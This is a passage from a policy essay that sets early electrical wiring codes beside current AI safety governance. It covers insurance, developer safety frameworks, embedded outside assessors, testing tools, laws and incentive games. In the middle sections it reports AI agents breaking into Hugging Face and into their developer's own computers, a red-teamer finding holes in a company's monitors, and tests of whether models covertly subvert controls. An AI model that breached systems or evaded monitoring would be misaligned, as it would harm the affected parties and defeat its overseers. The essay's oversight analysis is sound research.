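| National Board of Fire Underwriters | About 25°F |
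| British Board of Trade | 30°F |
| Kennelly's hand test | 36°F |

Greene suggested that the code should state the temperature rise, because readers couldn't tell from the currents alone why two lists differed. Stone asked whether heat might damage the insulation long before it started a fire. Kennelly knew of no such danger, but the 1897 code guarded against it. The code allowed 312 amperes in a 0000 wire with weatherproof covering and only 210 in one with rubber. According to a note, the lower limit was there to stop heat from gradually ruining the rubber.

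The delegates also argued over the insurers' wish that wires inside walls run through tubes with an insulating lining. Stone objected that this tied builders to two or three patented products and made concealed wiring almost unaffordable. Others said that well-insulated wire in a smooth iron pipe was safe, and Harrison Smith, who worked for a power company, said a building wired in zinc tubes twelve years earlier had given no trouble. Merrill was not persuaded. He knew of two AC wires fixed to a door frame under the same metal staples that had lasted eight years, "but it is not good construction".

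The delegates could not settle such questions in two days, so they appointed a drafting committee of seven, three of them from insurance organisations. The committee was to send the printed codes to insurers, city electricians and other interested people, collect their criticisms and prepare a single draft. The delegates could not commit their associations to the draft, so each association would have to approve it itself.

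### The National Electrical Code of 1897

The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897 lists nine associations whose delegates had voted unanimously to recommend it. All nine had approved it by the 1899 edition of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules' *National Electric Code*. The Factory Mutuals told their members that the code hardly changed what the Mutuals already required in mills.

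Some of its rules were:

- Every generator needed a name-plate with its maker's name, its capacity in volts and amperes, and its normal speed.
- A joint between wires had to be "both mechanically and electrically secure without solder". The electrician then had to solder it and cover it with insulation as good as the wire's own.
- Transformers could not go inside any building except a power station, unless the inspectors gave special permission.

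Only the transformer rule depended on the type of current. The code grouped its rules mainly by the equipment's location and voltage, and its section on outdoor work applied to "all systems and voltages". This grouping was partly new, since *The National Electrical Code* (1896), Pierce and Richardson's guide to the insurers' previous code, still has a separate class for alternating systems. The type of current mattered so little because, as the guide explains, safety depended on keeping the current in its proper circuit, which was mostly a matter of insulation.

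One of the code's thresholds for wiring inside buildings was 300 volts. Brown had wanted to ban AC above that voltage, but the code allowed higher voltages under stricter rules.

Inspectors had considerable discretion because the code repeatedly used the word "approved" and often left the local inspection department to decide what it meant. An insurer could refuse to cover a building that its inspector had rejected, but Brophy told the conference that, although established contractors gave him no difficulty, others did cheap work and hid it from the insurers and the city. Massachusetts had therefore made every city appoint an inspector of wires. Pittsburgh enforced its rules by ordinance, and its delegate, Morris Mead, did not want a national code to depend on voluntary compliance, or "Please, will you".

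### Four conditions, and how AI compares

This route to common rules took 16 years and depended on four conditions:

- Losses were frequent, and insurers could count them.
- The insurers paid for those losses, so they gained from preventing them.
- The rules fitted either current, so no manufacturer had to lose for the others to agree.
- Inspectors could refuse approval, and a refusal cost the owner something.

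None of these is among the forces in premise 1, which is about the choice of current. The wiring rules are arguably the more useful precedent for AI, but only if the same conditions hold.

AI products already cause ordinary, countable losses, such as bad advice from a chatbot or a leak of private data. Some are large. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But AI claims are harder to learn from than wiring fires were, because the products change faster. A switch approved in 1895 was much the same in 1898, whereas a developer may replace its model several times in a year, and last year's claims are then about a product that nobody uses any more.

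Many insurers are trying to avoid covering harm from AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI after insurers asked for a way to handle the new risk (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). The broadest form applies to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages property. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other harms that arise from generative AI. By July insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use these forms, a lawyer told Carrier Management (2026). Some insurers have gone further, with "absolute" exclusions that apply to any use or development of AI (Lathrop GPM, *The AI Coverage Gap*).

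Many losses may still be insured. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that a cyber or property policy might pay if an AI logistics system failed and interrupted a company's business. Other policies do not mention AI, which leaves the insurer and policyholder to argue after a loss about whether it is covered. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market with no clear standard.

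Exclusions could be a step toward proper cover. The law firm Fenwick compares them with the early history of cyber insurance, in which insurers first covered hacking without meaning to, then excluded it, and then sold separate policies for it. Allen (2026) is more worried, and in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes four government measures to help an AI insurance market develop. Exclusions harm safety as well as the economy, because an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it and no claims to learn from. If Chicago's insurers had excluded the fair's wiring, they would not have needed Merrill to inspect it.

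Writing rules that fit every system looks like the easiest condition to meet, at least for companies that use AI models instead of developing them. An insurer can require a customer to cap an AI agent's spending, record its actions and have a person approve large payments, whichever developer made the model. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, comes closest to copying Merrill's arrangement. It combines insurance with audits against AIUC-1, its standard for AI agents. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers of other insurers, has offered cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018.

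Tying a certificate to insurance helps because somebody loses money if the certificate is wrong. But if the policy pays for only small losses and excludes the worst ones, the certifier has little at stake in the cases that matter most. It would also help to know how many applicants fail, a figure Underwriters Laboratories could give for its own applicants. There does not yet seem to be a public record of claims that shows whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones.

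If banks insist on insurance, a small company selling them an AI agent could lose the sale when an insurer refuses cover, much as a switch that insurers rejected lost its place in the mills. A frontier developer can carry on without full cover and pay for losses from its own funds. Its customers are also unlikely to know which safeguards an insurer would have asked for.

### Whether insurers can price a catastrophe

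AI safety researchers worry most about losses that have not happened. Suppose an AI accident would cost $500 billion. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, a fair premium, before the insurer's costs, is $500 million a year. If the chance is 1 in 100, it is $5 billion. Ten years without an accident would hardly help an insurer choose between these prices, because such a record is 99 per cent likely in the first case and 90 per cent likely in the second. The insurer of 1,000 mills could learn more about its risk from a single year of fires.

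An insurer would also need to have the $500 billion. According to Sellers, Anthropic warns investors in a filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. Fire insurers faced a smaller version of this problem in the Great Chicago Fire of 1871, and one answer was to avoid insuring too many buildings in the same district. Spreading risk this way is harder with AI, because customers in many cities may depend on one model and suffer from the same fault on the same day.

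Insurance can still play a part when nobody can price the worst case, as it does in nuclear power. American law requires each large reactor to carry about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, all reactor owners pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, and the law caps their liability at that amount. The shared fund gives every owner a reason to care how carefully the others run their plants. A similar arrangement would give frontier AI developers a financial interest in their competitors' safety practices, but a law would have to make them join, and other people would bear any losses above the cap.

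## How AI testing and safety practices are being chosen

Nine associations approved the wiring code of 1897, so inspectors in Boston and Pittsburgh could work from the same text. Frontier AI developers have no shared text like this, and the largest ones each publish their own safety framework. Outside assessors negotiate separate terms with each company. But the frameworks have grown more alike, first because developers copied each other and more recently because of laws in Europe and California.

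### What the safety frameworks have in common

Safety frameworks spread among AI developers without needing a merger or a large buyer. METR proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic adopted a framework that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks by February 2025. Seventeen Chinese developers made comparable promises.

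xAI, the developer of Grok, has been slower to commit itself than the other three companies in this table, and in 2025 it missed its own deadline for a final framework.

| Developer and version | Threshold for biological weapons | Safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Separate levels for known and novel weapons | Filters on dangerous requests, stronger security for the model's files | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
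| OpenAI, May 2026 | Separate levels for known and novel weapons | Protections in proportion to the level, and no release if the remaining risk is too high | Executives, with advice from a Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Significant help to people with low to medium resources | A written safety case before public release, stronger security | Internal review bodies |
| xAI, August 2025 | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Filters and training to refuse | Employees named as "risk owners" |

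xAI's limit is the easiest to check, but a precise limit can still be a loose one. Its framework also uses a test that puts a model under pressure to lie, and the model passes if it lies less than half the time. The 1-in-20 rule measures how often the model refuses, which tells an outsider little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

Developers have sometimes acted alike without agreeing on a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic added protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions for its own reasons in July, and Google DeepMind reported an early warning for one of its models in August. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the May 2026 document in the table, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not show they were below it.

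That document also shows how a law can add a subject to a company's framework without settling what the company must do about it. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks tracked under its older Preparedness Framework. Three months later, the European Union's code of practice named harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's new framework uses the same four headings, but it sets no danger levels for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory", and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

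The definition of severe harm reflects California's influence. It includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the state's law uses almost the same figures. OpenAI also keeps the Preparedness Framework, and warns that its definitions may differ. Anthropic likewise has both a compliance document for California and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

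Outside testers used to see a model mostly in the weeks before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions and release candidates of its o3 model to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught OpenAI's agents breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors work and how its staff respond to alarms.

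In September 2026 the leaders of several developers promised to let assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four agreements on 16 November.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six people, with nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | METR's own reports; redactions but no veto |
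| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and staff | Two reports; redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then its monitoring | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | Independent reports; redactions |
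| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | One report; redactions, and no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Analysis of the model's internal workings | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them public |

(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.)

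Anthropic gave METR the broader access, but the public did not necessarily learn more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

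METR had far less trouble with redactions in the spring, when it examined the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside four companies. Except where it said otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, because the speed of a company's research is a trade secret. But the problem may be more general, because an assessor who sees more will also see more that the company wants to keep private.

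OpenAI's terms limit what assessors learn as well as what they publish. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and any request for further access. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some authority over OpenAI and will also receive the full, unredacted report.

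Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation, such as that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which also say that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

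OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. A delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company fixes it. It is harder to defend if customers are using the model in the meantime and would have acted differently had they known what the report found.

Critics say that OpenAI has not given assessors the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised on 12 September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people,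 that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees, but he also thinks OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves some credit for doing this voluntarily. A narrow assessment can still be useful if its limits are clear in the report, and OpenAI has agreed to let assessors explain them.

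A more basic objection, which applies to both companies, is that their assessors may not be a meaningful check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has acknowledged that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before the six METR staff started, but their arrival does not resolve the objection about authority. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. As far as the published terms show, no assessor at either company can stop a release.

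### Whether a shared assessor could spread a common practice

METR works inside both companies, so it could ask both the same questions. It has already done this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a single exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. This exercise is closer to a common measurement than anything in the companies' own frameworks.

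The autumn arrangements are less comparable. METR's October assessment at Anthropic was about the speed of research, and its first assignment at OpenAI is about one training run, so readers won't be able to tell from the two reports which company is safer.

Apollo has had some success in spreading a method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposed that assessors try to confirm or refute specific safety claims by a developer. Within seven weeks, OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo test four claims:

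- Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers' controls.
- Strong tests do not provoke models into doing so.
- Models have not tried to do so during internal use.
- Their reasoning would give them away if they did.

If Apollo or someone else tested the same four claims at Anthropic and Google, the results would be much easier to compare than three companies' separate accounts of their own safeguards.

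The terms of an assessment could become standard too. Transluce will report the conditions it worked under using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. It also recommends that assessors look first at how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. OpenAI's pilots are too short to meet the recommendation for continuous assessment, but OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

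Assessors can also influence the companies they examine. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI that automates research, then updated its review in anticipation of changes Anthropic planned to make. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could repair those, but METR could not simply pass the details to OpenAI. Because of confidentiality, an assessor can ask rival companies the same questions much more freely than it can share one company's answers with another.

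Relying on one assessor everywhere would also create new risks. An assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to paid AI services from it in March and probed its public systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses. A single assessor may also miss the same problem at every company it examines. Several assessors using one published method would avoid most of these risks.

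### Shared tests and reports

The most widely shared testing software seems to be Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released for free in May 2024. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure the model follows to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the results.

There is good evidence that Inspect has spread beyond the British government. METR switched to it from its own software. Inspect's public collection includes dangerous-capability tests from Google DeepMind, and Anthropic built Petri, its tool for probing how models behave, on Inspect. But there seems to be no public count of Inspect's users, and none of these examples shows that a developer relies on Inspect for the tests it uses to decide whether to release a model.

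Inspect lets the evaluator choose the number of attempts, which can greatly change a score. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, a developer that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent. One that allows ten will report about 89 per cent, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. Inspect can record such choices, but people still have to agree on them.

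In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing test scenarios involves so many choices that "no single research team" could explore them all. The companies did not need to agree on a common threshold, and each got results from tests it had not designed.

An outside organisation can also provide a common measure for all developers. OpenAI reported GPT-5's results on METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. OpenAI also used a virology test from SecureBio. Both organisations test other developers' models too, so outsiders can compare results across companies.

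Reporting formats have so far standardised the questions more than the answers. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* is an international questionnaire about how organisations manage AI risks. One participant answered "yes" when asked whether it used incident reports to identify risks. It described measuring risk with a mix of numerical scores and expert judgement but gave no results. An organisation with much weaker safeguards could give the same answers.

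Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* uses stricter questions, but it scores disclosure. A developer can earn a point by naming the software it uses to collect web pages. Scoring disclosure makes companies easier to compare on openness, but a company could score well by clearly describing a poor practice.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) found that its members' frameworks typically assess a model in two stages, first what it can do and then whether the protections are good enough. Outside assessors can help with either stage "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is.

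### Formal committees and government testing

The best-known formal standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, for example by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. Anthropic obtained certification in January 2025, and OpenAI says the standard informs its approach. The standard does not set a capability level at which a developer must withhold a model, so two certified companies could make opposite decisions about whether to release the same model.

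Pistillo proposed that formal bodies fill this gap by standardising "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous. For example, a model could hardly deceive its testers unless it could recognise a test. These skills should be easier to define and measure than "meaningfully improved assistance", a phrase over which reasonable people can disagree. Developers would first seek agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, and ISO, IEC or a national body would then turn the result into a standard that frameworks and laws could cite. Formal bodies do not yet appear to have published such a standard.

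Europe has been slow to write AI standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards in support of the EU's AI Act, and they missed the April 2025 deadline. That November the Commission proposed postponing some of the Act's duties, partly because the standards were not ready. The standards mainly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The EU relies on its code of practice to address the dangerous capabilities of frontier models.

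In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models and writes voluntary guidance. A January 2026 draft covers how to run automated tests of language models and report the results. It would be a measurement standard if developers adopted it.

The White House has meanwhile moved faster and explained less. In June, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported that OpenAI would comply with a voluntary executive order. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved each customer's access, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). In August the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing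 AI models remains hidden*.

There may be good reasons to keep some tests secret, since a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. But insurers, smaller developers and other governments cannot adopt a standard they have not seen. The delegates of 1896, by contrast, had five rival codes printed side by side before they tried to write a common one.

### What the laws prescribe

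The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still show that it complies with the Act, but by other means.

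Signatories to the code must assess the four named risks, give regulators a report on each covered model, bring in outside evaluators unless an exception applies, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They must also define measurable levels of risk, but each company writes its own. An earlier draft, which Pistillo quotes, had asked signatories to define those levels where possible "on a fixed and comparable scale", which would have come much closer to a common threshold.

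American state laws are less extensive. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks, but they will have only 72 hours to report an incident and will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A developer covered by both laws has good reason to build its reporting system around the 72-hour deadline.

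Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, but it will do less about weak rules, because the state has set no common threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Auditors could help create that threshold by using the same tests, but they could also compete for clients by asking easier questions.

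| Practice | Kind of standard | Route | Practice prescribed, or developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Company policy | Imitation, then law | Developer's own |
| Embedded assessment | Company policy, set by contract | Public promises and negotiation | Terms differ by company |
| AEF-1 | Safety, for how assessors work | Committee | Prescribes minimum conditions for assessors |
| Inspect | Compatibility | Voluntary adoption | Users choose the tests and settings |
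| Hiroshima reports | Compatibility, with little common measurement | Intergovernmental committee | Prescribes questions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Safety, for management procedures | Committee | Prescribes a process |
| White House testing framework | Unclear while unpublished | Government request | Unknown |
| EU code | Safety | Law, through a voluntary code | Prescribes steps; thresholds are the developer's own |
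| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Safety, for incident reporting | Law | Prescribes reports; framework is the developer's own |
| SB 315 | Safety, for auditing | Law | Prescribes audits; framework is the developer's own |

Most of these rules require a developer to have a procedure and tell people about it, but very few specify what result the procedure must reach. Such rules are easier to agree on, which has probably helped frameworks spread, but a company can comply with nearly everything in the table while setting its danger level higher than a competitor would.

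### Whether standards come too late and favour large companies

The delay in Europe supports the objection that formal standards cannot keep up with AI. A committee may need several years to agree on a standard, and by the time it approves a test, every new model may pass it easily or have learned to recognise it.

Wasi and colleagues answer that standards should come in separate modules with numbered versions, so that a committee can replace one part without reopening the rest. Similarly, the electrical insurers' code changed slowly, but the Factory Mutuals revised their lists of approved fittings every three months. An AI standard could likewise set how to run and report a test, while a smaller group kept the list of tests up to date. This would work less well for a rule that sets a danger level, because the people affected will want a say each time it changes.

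The other objection is that standards protect companies that are already large. Suppose a full set of outside assessments costs $10 million a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer with $14 billion and 2 per cent for one with $500 million, and a start-up might not be able to pay at all. Wasi and colleagues accept that incumbents can capture a standard or tie it to software they own. They recommend open rules, free example software and public help for smaller companies.

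New York's revenue threshold protects small developers more directly, by exempting them. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company with few sales could release a powerful open-weight model, and nobody could withdraw it afterwards.

Large developers can also influence the content of a standard. OpenAI told NPR that it hopes to help establish industry-wide best practices for embedded assessments. It knows more than most about how these assessments work in practice, but it also has an interest in making its current restrictions the norm. In 1896, manufacturers' representatives won the right to speak at future conferences on the wiring rules, but not to vote. Pistillo proposes that developers begin in the Frontier Model Forum, which is an association of AI companies, so assessors, insurers and the public would have to get their votes at the later, formal stage.

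## Incentives to adopt a common AI safety practice, and evidence of what works

AI developers have agreed on procedures more readily than on a common danger level. Premise 2 was that AI safety practices resemble electrical systems in the ways that made contest, merger and a large buyer decisive. Whether they do depends on what a company gains or loses by doing what its competitors do, and two small games show how much that can vary. (The payoffs are invented.)

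### The format game and the safeguard game

Two developers, A and B, each have to choose a format for reporting incidents, and each prefers its own. If they use different formats, nobody can compare their reports, and neither developer gains anything.

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | A gets 2, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |
| A uses B's format | Both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |

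Once both use A's format, B may still prefer the other one, but switching back alone would cut B's payoff from 1 to 0. A would lose even more by leaving. So the agreement holds without enforcement, for much the same reason that later buyers in Arthur's model join the leading technology.

Reaching the agreement is harder. If the developers choose at the same moment without talking, the only pattern of random choice that neither can improve on by changing its own odds is for each to insist on its own format two times in three. They then fail to match five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of two thirds, less than the 1 it would get if they settled on the other's format. If they tossed a coin to choose a shared format, each would average 1½. A committee can therefore help a lot without any power to punish.

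In the other game, each developer decides whether to adopt a safeguard, such as monitoring that catches AI agents breaking into other companies' systems. Adopting it costs the developer 3. Each adoption gives both developers 2, because an accident at either company would bring new restrictions and public distrust on both. If both adopt, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
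| A adopts | Both get 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| A does not adopt | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

If B adopts the safeguard, A gets 1 by adopting it and 2 by not adopting it. If B does not adopt it, A gets −1 by adopting it and 0 by not adopting it. A is better off by 1 without the safeguard in either case, and so is B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither adopts and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted.

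A penalty of 2 for not adopting reverses the result. If B adopts, A now gets 1 by adopting and 0 by not adopting. If B does not adopt, A gets −1 by adopting and −2 by not adopting. Both developers therefore adopt, so neither is penalised. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if developers expected every violation to be caught. If inspectors catch only 40 per cent of violations, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 0.8, which is below 1, so developers again do better by not adopting.

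The developers can also punish each other if they play repeatedly. Each could promise to keep the safeguard for as long as the other does, and to drop it for good otherwise. A developer that cheats then gets 2 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps its promise gets 1 every year. Keeping the promise is the better choice if, each year, there is a better than even chance that the contest will last another year. The threat may not help much with AI, since some developers expect the race to be over soon. It also fails if developers can't see whether a competitor has kept its promise.

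### Where real practices belong

| Practice | Closer to | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing software | Format game | Developers may keep their most important tests private |
| A common format for incident reports | Format game | A developer with a bad record loses by becoming comparable |
| Monitoring AI agents during training | Safeguard game | It also protects the developer's own computers |
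| Security against theft of a model | Safeguard game | The developer also has commercial reasons to prevent theft |
| Delaying or withholding a dangerous model | Safeguard game | The model may be bad for customers too |

The choice between AC and DC was not purely a format game, because a station in one town gained little from matching a station in another. But it was closer to a format game than to the other game, because a company that adopted AC got most of the benefit itself and did not need a competitor to follow.

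OpenAI has proposed practices of both kinds. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents, which belong mostly in the format game. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits belong in the safeguard game, because a developer that ignored them would get ahead of those that respected them.

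A developer in the safeguard game can reasonably ask for rules that it would not follow alone. Each developer gets 0 if neither adopts the safeguard and 1 if a penalty makes both adopt it, so each should want the penalty. In September, Axios published a report headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Such a request need not be hypocritical, even from a company that is racing.

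The numbers can be hard to find for a practice such as monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system that the company expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

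OpenAI estimates that its monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the computing it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because the figure does not cover the company's other computing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers. Still, a competitor that skipped the monitoring could do the same work with about a sixth less computing.

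Much of the benefit of monitoring goes to OpenAI itself, because its agents also compromised its own research computers in July. If protecting those computers is worth more than 1 in the safeguard game, OpenAI gains by monitoring, regardless of what its competitors do.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

The clearest evidence that developers are in a safeguard game comes from Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February removed that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

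Anthropic's main reason was a "collective action problem", which is the safeguard game with more players. The company argued that if one developer paused while the others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told Time that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

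In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger level, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Politics had turned against regulation. Some protections also looked impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had reported that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

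The new policy contains three conditional promises:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and will delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

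Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead applies when waiting would do it little harm. Its promise to delay when competitors are careful is an offer to adopt safeguards if the others do, which is how players can escape the safeguard game when they play repeatedly. But this promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If four competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of qualifying, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all four did. In December 2026 several developers are close to the frontier and their safeguards are hard to compare, so neither promise seems likely to apply.

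OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

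Clauses like these could interact badly. A careless newcomer might lead OpenAI to relax a requirement, and Anthropic could then decide that not every competitor had strong protections. Neither company would have broken its policy. OpenAI's four conditions, especially the duty to announce a change, make this less likely, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

Many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that they could not rely much on any developer's safety promises. Anthropic can answer that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the promise did not yet require a pause when Anthropic changed it. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can do that, and people valued the original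 promise because it limited Anthropic's freedom not to pause.

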